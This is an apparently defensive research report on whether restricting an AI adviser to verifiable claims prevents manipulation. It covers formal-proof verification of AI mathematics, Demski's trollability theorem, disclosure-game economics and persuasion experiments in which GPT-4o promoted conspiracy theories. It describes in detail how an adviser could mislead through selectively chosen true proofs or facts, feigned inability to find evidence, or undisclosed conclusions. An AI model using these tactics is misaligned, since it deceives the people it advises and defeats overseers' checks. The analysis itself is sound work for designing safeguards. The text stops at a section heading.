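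Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof a day later. They used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an inert copy so that malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the communities separately compared the formal statement with the accepted definition of the hypothesis. A few more checks were still running on November 22, and the certification is not a decision by the Clay Institute.

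The reader has to trust only one short statement, the Mathlib definitions behind it, and several checkers that are unlikely to share a mistake. Alpöge said he was presenting the proof before mastering the mathematics around it, but that hardly affects whether readers can rely on it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes mathematicians as divided over the worth of a proof that a computer has checked and nobody has read in full. A full reading would probably do little to settle whether the hypothesis is true, but it would greatly improve anyone's understanding of why.

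The certification also settles a claim from OpenAI's October release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the release's results a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This follows immediately if all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The manuscript's argument could still be wrong, so the truth of its conclusion is not enough reason to reuse its method.

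Some statements are harder to review. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and said on November 10 that they were satisfied. They published about a million lines of Lean, but the 1,147-page written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand", had not been released. Stating what it means for such a theory to exist presumably takes many more definitions than stating the Riemann hypothesis, so most readers have to rely on the five reviewers. OpenAI chose the committee, but anyone with the expertise can now repeat its check.

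Expert time is the main obstacle to reviewing everything this way. If two experts each needed a day per statement, the roughly 156 formalized results from October would take about 312 working days in total, and few of those results are famous enough to attract volunteers quickly. Agreeing on statements before the AI starts work would save much of this effort. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems takes a similar approach. Outside participants submit proofs of predetermined theorems, and anyone can read the formal statements, so one careful review of a statement serves every later attempt to prove it.

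### Which results matter and which ones appear

Fixing a theorem's statement does not show whether the theorem is worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found only seven relevant. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the claimed results on a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, but AI systems made that ranking. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of its 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Lean would accept a valid proof of either kind, so readers must rely on the accompanying prose to learn whether a result is a full solution or a special case.

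A result can also be more important than its description suggests. In December, Фраза's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relayed a New Scientist report about an OpenAI proof on the complexity of circuits. The proof contained a more important result than the one OpenAI had asked for, but it took outside researchers who knew the field, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, to notice it.

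OpenAI also decided which results to release. The 372 problems in its release are about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it gave the model. In August, OpenAI released ten results and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but Willison (2026) pointed out at the time that it hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. Publishing the total this time was an improvement. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, which he says is how open science works.

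It is unclear who chose some of the questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about it. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose some of the theorems it proved, a freedom Bob did not want the provability oracle to have.

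## Changing a mathematician's beliefs by choosing which proofs to show

An adviser that picks which theorems to prove can change what a reader believes about a question that none of those theorems settles. Abram Demski, who studies how idealized agents should reason, showed that such an adviser can push the reader's confidence in an unsettled conjecture as close to 0% or 100% as it likes, and back again, any number of times. It can do this while presenting only valid proofs of correctly stated theorems, all of which a proof assistant would accept. *An Untrollable Mathematician*, a follow-up to this result, calls this weakness "trollability".

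### Updating on proofs

Demski's reader is a program that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and updates it by Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to follow with odds, which are the probability that a statement x is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. When new evidence arrives, the reader divides the probability of that evidence if x is true by its probability if x is false, then multiplies the odds by the result.

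Suppose x is Goldbach's conjecture and the reader starts at even odds. A computer checks many more even numbers and finds no exception. The search was certain to find none if the conjecture is true, and the reader thinks it had a 50% chance of finding none if the conjecture is false. The reader therefore multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, which raises the probability from 50% to about 67%.

Proofs of implications also count as evidence. "x implies t" rules out only the case in which x is true and t is false. A reader who learns it has to drop any probability they gave that case, which counts against x. For example, the axiom of choice, a standard assumption in set theory, implies that a solid ball can be cut into a few pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size. This is the Banach–Tarski paradox, and someone who finds it absurd may reasonably trust the axiom less after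 seeing the proof.

The consequence t can be ordinary and unrelated to x, because "x implies t" holds whenever t is true. For example, the 1,000th decimal digit of π is 9, so it's a theorem that Goldbach's conjecture implies that this digit is 9. A reader who hasn't calculated the digit gives t a probability of 10%, whether or not the conjecture is true. If the reader starts with even odds on the conjecture, learning the theorem lowers them from 1:1 to 1:10, which is a drop in probability from 50% to about 9%.

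This looks like a mistake, and the reader would undo it on learning that the digit really is 9. The digit was equally likely to be 9 whether or not the conjecture is true, so the reader's probability for the conjecture would return to 50%. The trick works because the reader records the theorem and ignores how the adviser proved it. A person who read the proof could notice that it never uses the conjecture, but a reader who sees only the checker's verdict can't. Hiding proofs to keep out harmful messages would therefore also hide this clue. An adviser that does show the proof could write it so that it appears to use the conjecture.

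### Why a suitable theorem always exists

The adviser needs a different theorem for a reader who already knows the digits of π. Demski's general result is that the adviser can always find one. The simpler of his two proofs, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, depends on a fact about Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A statement is provable if it follows from these axioms, and refutable if its negation does. No program can always finish and also answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it may give either answer to statements that are neither.

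Suppose someone had such a program, S. A standard technique for making statements refer to themselves produces a statement g that means "S answers no to g". If S answers no, anyone can run S and confirm it, so g is provable and S has given the wrong answer. If S answers yes, running it shows that g is false, so g is refutable and S is wrong again.

The reader's own beliefs could serve as such a program. Given any statement s, it would answer yes if the reader's probability for s given x is more than 1/2, and no otherwise. This program must give a wrong answer for some statement. If it answers no for a provable statement, that statement is a theorem t with P(t given x) at most 1/2. If it answers yes for a refutable statement c, then "not c" is a theorem whose probability given x is less than 1/2, so the adviser can use "not c" as t. The adviser can find t by going through the theorems one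 at a time and calculating the reader's probability for each given x. This search always ends, though it may take a long time.

### Halving the odds

The adviser now proves "x implies t". Before the update, the case in which x is true had probability P(x). Only the part in which t is also true survives, and that part has probability P(x) × P(t given x). The case in which x is false loses nothing. So:

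new odds of x = P(x) × P(t given x) ÷ P(not x) = P(t given x) × old odds

Since P(t given x) is at most 1/2, the odds of x fall by at least half. For example, if P(x) = 0.5 and P(t given x) = 0.4, the weight on x falls to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, while the weight on "not x" stays at 0.5. The new P(x) is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29.

A program can still calculate the reader's probabilities after the update, so the same argument gives another theorem. Halving even odds ten times gives odds of 1 to 1,024, a probability just under 0.1%. To raise the probability of x instead, the adviser lowers the probability of "not x" in the same way, by proving theorems of the form "not x implies t". The table uses invented probabilities to show how one reader updates on five theorems.

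| Theorem the adviser proves | Reader's probability for t beforehand | Odds of x afterwards | P(x) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| x implies t<sub>1</sub> | 0.4, assuming x | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| x implies t<sub>2</sub> | 0.5, assuming x | 0.2 to 1 | 17% |
| x implies t<sub>3</sub> | 0.25, assuming x | 0.05 to 1 | 5% |
| not x implies t<sub>4</sub> | 0.1, assuming not x | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |
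| not x implies t<sub>5</sub> | 0.1, assuming not x | 5 to 1 | 83% |

The proof assumes very little about the reader. The reader's probabilities must be computable and obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". The reader must never give a theorem a probability of zero, and must start out unsure about x. Demski also considered a more cautious reader that updates on the fact that a theorem is provable, instead of on the theorem itself. The adviser can manipulate that reader too, under slightly different conditions.

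If someone later proves x and shows the reader the proof, the reader's probability for x goes to 100% and stays there. But people often have to act before then. Suppose a bank must choose an encryption system this year, and one candidate is secure only if x is true. An adviser that favored a competing system could keep the bank's confidence in x below 0.1% until it signed the contract, even if a proof of x appeared a year later.

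### Why predicting the adviser doesn't help

A clever reader might learn the adviser's habits, but this limits the total loss of confidence in x only if the reader's predictions improve quickly enough. If the reader is already 99% sure, assuming x, that t is true, then a proof of "x implies t" lowers the odds of x by only 1%. If successive proofs multiply the odds by 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, the product of these factors never falls below 0.89. The factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on also approach 1, but after 999 theorems their product is 1/1,000.

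Demski sketched a proof that no computable reader can improve quickly enough. His adviser works through a list of all the theorems of arithmetic and shows the reader "x implies t<sub>1</sub>", "x implies t<sub>2</sub>" and so on, without having to look for theorems that the reader doubts. After n theorems, the product of the factors is the probability that the reader originally gave, assuming x, to t<sub>1</sub> through t<sub>n</sub> all being true. If that product never fell below some positive number, the reader must have originally given a positive probability to all the theorems being true. Someone could then draw statements at random according to the reader's beliefs and have a positive chance of producing a complete, consistent set of answers to every question in arithmetic. No program has such a chance, even if it can toss coins. The product therefore shrinks toward zero, and so does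 the reader's confidence in x.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the problem to the reader's initial hypotheses. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a theory as rich as arithmetic, so none of these hypotheses is right about all of them. As the reader learns more theorems, its beliefs keep changing instead of converging.

This adviser knows nothing about the reader's beliefs and proves its theorems in a predictable order, and the reader may have far more computing power. Even so, the reader is safe only if it proves the theorems before the adviser gets to them, in an order the adviser can't influence, so that it has nothing left to update on. But the reader's own order might also be misleading and lead it to a false belief with no adviser present. Demski worried about this more than about outside manipulation.

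### Eisenstat's answer

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a Bayesian reader, found by Sam Eisenstat, that nobody can manipulate without limit. The reader treats the theorems it hears as random draws from all sentences, where each sentence has a fixed positive weight and the weights add up to 1. Sentences are drawn one at a time, forever, skipping any that contradict the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The reader's probability for a sentence is the chance that it appears in the resulting sequence.

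When the adviser's fifth statement is "x implies t", this reader updates on the fact that the adviser made that statement fifth, whereas the readers Demski studied updated only on the implication being true, or on its being provable.

Suppose that after this announcement the next draw is equally likely to be x, "not x", t or "not t". If x comes up, x is true. If "not x" comes up, x is false, and the same holds for "not t" because x implies t. If t comes up, x and "not x" are equally likely. The probability of x is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 37.5%, down from 50% before the announcement.

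The adviser can still move this reader, but only within limits. While x is undecided, the lottery might draw it next, so its probability can't fall below its weight. Likewise, it can't rise above 1 minus the weight of "not x". If x has a weight of 2% and "not x" has a weight of 3%, the reader's probability for x will stay between 2% and 97%, no matter how many implications the adviser proves. The other reader's probability fell below 0.1% after ten halvings, which can't happen here.

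The beliefs of Eisenstat's reader also converge. If the adviser never decides a statement x either way, some finite group of undecided sentences is large enough that the lottery would almost certainly draw x or "not x" before any undecided sentence outside the group. The sentences in the group have only finitely many combinations of true and false, so the adviser eventually rules out every combination it ever will. Its later announcements hardly change the probability of x. The final probability depends only on which sentences the adviser ever announces, not on their order.

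An earlier method, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), avoids endless swings by giving up strict Bayesian updating. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in x pays $1 if x is true. If the price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents a share on each swing. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, so every price eventually settles, whatever program supplies the theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the algorithm is impractical and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. An adviser could still mislead someone in the short term by moving the price many times before it settles.

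### What the bounds leave open

The adviser's choice of what to announce can still affect the reader's final probabilities, because Eisenstat's limit depends on which sentences are ever announced. An adviser that eventually announced every theorem would have no influence on those probabilities. But real advisers stop at some point, and one that left out a whole branch of mathematics could permanently change what the reader believes. The order of the announcements also affects the reader's beliefs at every stage before the limit, which is when the reader has to make all its decisions.

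The bounds can be very wide. The weights add up to 1 across infinitely many sentences, so nearly all of them must be tiny. To guarantee that a question's probability stays between 1% and 99%, the reader must give at least 1% to the statement and another 1% to its negation. It can do this for at most 49 questions, since 50 would use up all the weight and leave none for other sentences. Someone would have to decide in advance which questions to protect. If the 50th question had a weight of 0.001% on each side, the adviser might be able to move its probability almost anywhere between 0.001% and 99.999%.

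Eisenstat's reader also never becomes suspicious of the adviser. After 1,000 theorems that all count against x, it still expects the next sentence to come from the same random process, whereas most people would have started to wonder about the adviser's motives after ten. The reader resists manipulation only because its assumptions about where theorems come from limit how far its beliefs can move.

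### How much this means for human readers

Few people would fall for the trick in its simplest form. They don't keep an exact probability for every statement, and someone who read that Goldbach's conjecture implies a fact about a digit of π would ignore it. *Embedded Agency* observes that human mathematicians seem to handle uncertainty about mathematics as easily as uncertainty about the world. Demski's theorem therefore can't be used to predict how much a person's beliefs would change, and it isn't evidence that a superhuman adviser could use proofs to make people believe anything. It does show that checking proofs can't protect every reader, because a reader that follows Bayes' rule exactly and accepts only theorems can still become almost certain of something false.

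A version with more relevant theorems might well work on people. Suppose a mathematician is undecided about the axiom of choice, and the adviser proves five consequences as odd as getting two balls from one. The adviser doesn't mention that in some versions of set theory without the axiom, a set can be divided into more parts than it has members, which is about as odd. The mathematician may conclude that only the axiom leads to absurdities. This is paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, and it doesn't require the reader to reason in an unusual way. An AI reader that stored explicit probabilities and updated them automatically would be closer to Demski's idealized reader and probably easier to manipulate.

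The obvious defense is to consider why the adviser said what it did. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can make only true statements but may leave things out, and points to a blue stamp on the box that is more common on boxes with diamonds. Bayesians usually advise the buyer to update on the fact that the arguer chose to mention the stamp. If the arguer would have found something favorable to mention about any box, the buyer has learned very little.

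Demski argued in 2020 that this advice is much harder to follow than it sounds, and that a computable reader can't follow it perfectly. Suppose the reader is sure that the adviser never states anything false, and takes seriously the possibility that the adviser will eventually state every theorem of arithmetic and nothing else. Conditional on that possibility, a reader who understood all the consequences would give every theorem a probability of 100%, since the adviser will state it, and every refutable statement 0%, since the adviser will state its negation. If the reader were computable, a program could use these probabilities to separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, but as before, no program can do that.

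The reader in this example may be able to predict the adviser's next statement perfectly, but it can't work out everything the adviser will ever say. In the worst case, it would need to know all of that to understand why the adviser made this statement.

People can settle for a rougher check, such as asking whether the adviser would have looked as hard for odd consequences of the opposite view. Demanding equal numbers of theorems on each side wouldn't be enough, because the adviser could pair a consequence of x that the reader finds very unlikely, at 0.1, with a consequence of "not x" that the reader already expects, at 0.9. Each pair multiplies the odds of x by 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1/9, so two pairs would lower the reader's belief in x from 50% to about 1.2%. It would be safer for the reader to choose the consequences and ask the adviser to prove or disprove each one, though the adviser could still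 claim not to have found some of the proofs.

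## A seller who cannot lie but may stay silent

Under the right conditions, a reader can learn everything relevant that an adviser knows by considering why it mentioned one fact and not another, even if the adviser would rather hide some of it and nobody forces it to speak. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of this argument in 1981. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman who may report or conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport them, because customers can test the product or the law forbids false advertising. An adviser restricted to verifiable claims is in much the same position. If the argument applies to it, selective disclosure can't mislead a reader who is suspicious enough, which is the strongest case for the restriction.

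### Reading silence as the worst news

Suppose everyone selling a second-hand bike has an inspector's certificate with a grade from 1 to 5. The five grades are equally common, and buyers know this. They pay $100 times the grade they expect, so a bike with a certified grade of 4 sells for $400. A seller can show the certificate or stay silent, but can't forge one.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect a 3 and pay $300. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 can get more by showing their certificates, so they do. The remaining bikes are 1s, 2s and 3s, worth $200 on average, so sellers with a 3 show their certificates too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, worth $150 on average, and sellers with a 2 can get $200 by showing theirs. Only the 1s are left, so buyers pay $100 for a bike whose seller shows no certificate, which is what it's worth.

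Economists call this unraveling. Buyers can get the same result without working through the steps by assuming that every silent seller has a 1. Vague statements unravel in the same way. Milgrom's salesman may say that a product is "at least" a certain grade, as long as it's true. But a seller with a 4 would have said "at least 4", so buyers can take "at least 3" to mean exactly 3.

Milgrom's proof is shorter. Take five sellers, one with each grade. None of them will accept less than the certificate would bring, so together they receive at least $100 + $200 + $300 + $400 + $500 = $1,500. If buyers aren't fooled on average, they pay a total equal to what the bikes are worth, which is also $1,500. So no seller can get more than the bike is worth. Milgrom assumes that buyers act on any report that bears on their decision. This excludes one case, in which buyers ignore all reports and sellers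 therefore don't make any.

The client with retirement savings could reason the same way. If an adviser trying to sell the fund says nothing about its largest one-year fall, the client can assume it was 60%. If the fall was actually 18%, the adviser would then do better to disclose it.

### What a suspicious reader has to know

To do this, the client has to know that funds have a largest one-year fall, that it matters, and which way the adviser is pushing. Suppose a fund's quality runs from 1 to 5, and the adviser is equally likely to be selling this fund or a rival. An adviser selling this fund hides a 1 or a 2, while one selling the rival hides a 4 or a 5. After a silence, the client can only expect a 3, and each kind of adviser is better off by keeping quiet. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) lists a bias of uncertain direction as one of several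 known reasons for unraveling to fail. It is a serious one here because people want this defense for AI systems whose aims they don't know.

Unraveling also requires that every silent group include someone who would gain by speaking up. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) finds that when nobody would gain, the outcome can be anything from full disclosure to none. For example, a customer who proves to a monopolist that she would pay up to $80 will be charged $80, so she gains nothing from the proof.

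The reader must also know what evidence the adviser has. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) gives the example of a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive. Suppose that 20 of 100 bike inspections produce no grade, and the other 80 produce 16 of each grade. Sellers without a grade have to stay silent, and if those with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, buyers can't tell them apart. The 52 bikes sold without a stated grade are worth 20 × $300 + 16 × $100 + 16 × $200 = $10,800, or about $208 each. That is more than the $200 a 2 would bring, so sellers with a 1 or a 2 have no reason to reveal it. The sellers who really have no grade lose out, since their bikes are worth $300 on average.

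Hummel and colleagues prove that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when the reader can't tell whether the sender is informed. Some sender would always gain by departing from it. They open with Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general, who told senators 64 times during a four-hour hearing in 2007 that he couldn't recall the answer. He had a reputation for a superb memory, but his motives remain unclear.

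The reader should be more suspicious when the adviser probably has more evidence. If only 10 of the 100 inspections had failed, a bike offered without a certificate would sell for about $171, and sellers with a 2 would show their certificates. Rappoport proves more generally that a reader who expects the sender to have more evidence responds less favorably to every message, whatever the reader's own preferences are. Senders therefore always prefer to seem poorly informed. He connects this with the "CSI effect", in which jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

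Readers should be very suspicious of an AI adviser that can search millions of documents in a minute, so the adviser has a lot to gain from seeming less capable than it is. It can easily claim "I couldn't find any figures on past losses", and a checker has no way to confirm that. The provability oracle's 0 was ambiguous for the same reason.

### When disclosure is costly

If showing a certificate costs $120, a seller with a 2 stays silent because showing it could gain them at most $100. Buyers can then no longer tell a 2 from a 1.

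Certificates for an AI adviser's claims can also be hard to produce. A reader who took every missing Lean proof in OpenAI's October release as a sign of a false theorem would probably have rejected many true ones. As proofs become easier to produce, a missing one will become better evidence that something is wrong. But readers won't gain time in the same way, so an adviser can always give lack of space as its reason for leaving something out.

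### Whether people are suspicious enough

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unraveling in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5 and showed it to a sender, who could report it truthfully or skip. A receiver then guessed the number to the nearest half. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. The instructions explained all this, so receivers knew that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report.

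The 324 participants played in one of three set-ups. Some kept the same role throughout and got no feedback. Others changed roles at random, either without feedback or with the secret number and their own earnings shown after every round. The working-paper version, revised in 2018, gives these results:

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
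| Senders reporting a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders reporting a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders reporting a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders reporting a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders reporting a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average secret number after a skip | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after a skip | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unraveling was about half complete. Senders disclosed nearly all the 4s and 5s, as the theory predicts, but hid more than half of the 2s in the sessions without feedback. Receivers were somewhat suspicious of silence and guessed below 3, which a completely naive receiver would have guessed, but their guesses were still about half a point too high. A sender with a 2 therefore did better on average by staying silent. Senders seem to have understood this, because their estimates of receivers' guesses were accurate on average. People who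 had played both roles could still be too trusting as receivers, even when they were shrewd as senders.

In the last 15 rounds, receivers who got feedback after every round guessed 1.50 on average after a skip, close to the true average of 1.46. Receivers with fixed roles and no feedback were still guessing 0.59 too high. Showing some participants a summary of how often everyone had reported each number didn't improve their guesses in five further rounds, and multiplying the stakes by ten left receivers' losses about the same.

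Jin, Luca and Martin point out that people buying a house or a car rarely get repeated feedback. People saving for retirement get even less, because they decide once and may not find out for years whether the advice was good. An adviser that talks to a million clients could measure how they react to each omission, while each client sees only one conversation. The experiment probably also made it easier than usual for receivers to be suspicious, since they could see that exactly one number was missing.

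Receivers may do worse when senders have several facts to disclose. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a laboratory experiment in which senders had two attributes to disclose instead of one. Senders disclosed more bad news because they expected that disclosing only one attribute would make receivers suspicious, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

### Five successes from 20 trials

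Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only some of the seller's data. In the equilibrium he describes, the seller reports the most favorable items that fit, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst item reported.

Suppose a drug either works or doesn't, and a doctor thinks the two equally likely. Each trial succeeds 70% of the time if the drug works and 50% of the time if it doesn't. An adviser with 20 verified trials shows the doctor five, all successful. If the doctor is naive and ignores how the five were chosen, each success multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4. Together they multiply the odds by 1.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 5.4, which raises the doctor's confidence from 50% to 84%.

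Now suppose the doctor knows that there were 20 trials and that the adviser always shows five successes if it has them. The doctor then learns only that at least five of the 20 trials succeeded. This was practically certain if the drug works and had a 99.4% chance if it doesn't, so the doctor's confidence stays at about 50%. The table gives the result for a doctor who knows how many trials the adviser held.

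| Trials the adviser held | Chance of at least five successes if the drug works | The same chance if it doesn't | Doctor's confidence after seeing five successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 3% | 84% |
| 10 | 95% | 62% | 60% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 99.4% | 50% |

The suspicious doctor avoids a mistake but learns almost nothing, because the adviser shows the same five certificates whether 14 of the 20 trials succeeded or only 10 did. Seeing all 20 results would raise the doctor's confidence to 84% in the first case and lower it to 15% in the second.

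Suspicion also hurts honest advisers. Suppose the doctor thinks the adviser is equally likely to have had five trials or 20. Five successes then raise the doctor's confidence to only 53%, even if the adviser had just five trials and all succeeded.

*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) reaches a similar result in a model of court cases. Hard evidence may mislead when the person presenting it has private information that is strong compared with what the evidence appears to establish. An adviser that knows much more than its reader will often be in that position.

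*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows that selection can make evidence more informative when the reader anticipates it, depending on how random errors are distributed. Suppose each trial measures how far a drug lowers blood pressure, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 20 results will be about 18.7 points too high on average, but its standard deviation will be only about 5 points. A reader who knows all this can subtract 18.7 and get a better estimate than from one trial picked at random. But if the adviser secretly ran 100 trials, the best result will be about 25 points too high on average, and the reader will overestimate the drug's effect by about 6 points.

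Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection on people in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. Senders could show at most one or three pieces of evidence, depending on the version. They chose from a pool that held either just that many pieces, or 10, or 50. Receivers knew the limit and the size of the pool. They became more suspicious when senders had more to choose from, but their guesses were still too high in every version. Their mistakes were about as large when senders hid bad evidence as when senders picked out good evidence. Picking out good evidence distorted guesses more overall because it was much more common.

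A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", helped receivers by withholding favorable evidence when the truth was unfavorable. Developers might train an AI adviser to do the same, but a defense against hostile advisers can't rely on this behavior.

Requiring the adviser to show a certain number of trials wouldn't help much, since it could easily show five. Farina and colleagues likewise conclude that such mandates are largely ineffective when the sender has far more evidence than it can show. The doctor could instead ask for 13 successes. If the adviser is known to hold 20 trials, it can produce 13 successes 77% of the time if the drug works and only 13% of the time if it doesn't. Thirteen successes would raise the doctor's confidence to 85%, and a refusal would lower it to 21%. This gives the doctor most of the information in the trials. But if the adviser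 secretly held 40 trials, it could nearly always produce 13 successes whether or not the drug worked.

### Proving that nothing was left out

Each of these readers needs to know how much the adviser is holding back. Milgrom acknowledges that his full-disclosure result in effect assumes buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." This report calls a certificate for such a statement a proof of completeness, and an adviser could try to supply one.

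The proof needs an agreed pool of evidence and a rule for deciding which items are relevant. It shows that the answer includes every item in the pool that is relevant under the rule. If the pool is finite and a program can apply the rule to each item, a checker can confirm this without trusting the adviser.

For the drug, the pool could be a public registry that lists every trial before it starts. The doctor's rule might be "all trials of this drug for this illness that were due to finish by last year". The adviser returns the result of each one, and the checker runs the rule on the registry and compares the two lists. If the registry has 20 matching trials and the adviser reports only 12, all successes, the doctor can count the other eight as failures, which puts the chance that the drug works at 49%. Any adviser with a better result among the eight has a reason to show it, so unraveling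 can start again.

Even requiring a company to number its trials in order would help. Rappoport gives the example of a CV, where applicants can choose how far back to start but can't hide later gaps. If the adviser shows trials 3, 7, 8, 12 and 19, the doctor knows there were at least 19. The adviser can hide the existence only of later trials.

Choosing the rule for which trials are relevant is harder. Suppose 10 of the 20 registered trials succeeded, and the adviser suggests counting only those with at least 200 patients, which sounds sensible because large trials are often better. Six trials qualify, and five of them succeeded. The adviser can prove that it has left out none of the six, and the doctor's confidence rises to 76%, although all 20 trials would have lowered it to 15%. If a trial has ten yes-or-no features, and a rule can require, forbid or ignore each one, the adviser has 3<sup>10</sup>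 = 59,049 rules to choose from. The doctor, or someone the doctor trusts, therefore has to fix the rule before the adviser sees the results.

A fixed rule about what to disclose prevents some useful tailoring. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that both sides can benefit when a sender uses personal information to decide what to tell each receiver, though the effects depend partly on how wary receivers are. A doctor treating an 80-year-old may be glad if the adviser leaves out the trials on teenagers. But a rule broad enough to prevent every omission that suits the adviser might require it to list 400 trials, and the doctor would then need a summary. A program could count the successes, but if the adviser wrote the summary, it would again be choosing what to mention.

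The registry can also miss manipulation that happens before results are reported. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) describes three ways a researcher can bias a trial: choosing which subjects to include, which of them get the treatment, and which results to report. A complete list of results addresses only the third.

Where nobody can write a rule in advance, a person could question the adviser about what it left out, as lawyers do with witnesses. But in Fluet and Lanzi's model of a court with two opposing parties (*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*), cross-examination meant to show that a party withheld relevant information makes judgments worse unless there are suitable safeguards.

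Proofs of completeness work best for trials, company accounts and other subjects where somebody already keeps a full list. They work much less well for conclusions an AI system has reached itself. Engineers could log every document it opened and every calculation it ran, but the log wouldn't necessarily contain every conclusion. For example, the fund's adviser might infer from scattered public figures that the fund will probably stop letting investors withdraw their money next year. It could give the client every figure in the prospectus, with a valid proof that none was missing, and still not disclose that conclusion.

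## Persuasion experiments with true statements

Receivers in the Harvard experiment on silence could see that exactly one number was missing, but someone talking to a chatbot has no comparable sign that something was left out. The chatbot can also keep supplying true facts for as long as the conversation lasts. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how much such conversations change people's beliefs. In one, researchers told an AI model to use only accurate statements while arguing for theories that were nearly all false. This comes close to testing an adviser that can mislead only by choosing which true facts to present.

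### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, because their belief had room to rise or fall. They randomly assigned each person to talk with an AI model that either promoted or opposed the theory. Participants typically sent four or five messages and then rated their belief again. An automated fact check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

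The first three studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Study 1 used a version with nearly all its safeguards removed, while Studies 2 and 3 used the standard version. In the first two studies, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In Study 3, the researchers still told it to persuade, but said it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments".

| Model and instruction | Participants | Average rise in belief when promoting | Average fall in belief when opposing | False claims when promoting |
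|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, may invent evidence (Study 1) | 1,092 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard model, may invent evidence (Study 2) | 814 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard model, accurate arguments only (Study 3) | 818 | 4.55 points | 10.98 points | 5.9% |

When the model could lie, it was about as good at promoting a theory as at opposing one. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. The truth instruction reduced the effect of promoting a theory by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.55, and left the effect of opposing one nearly unchanged. This is good evidence that a rule about accuracy can favor accurate beliefs over false ones. But even with the instruction, promotion by the model still strengthened people's belief in theories that were mostly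 false.

### Why the effect fell

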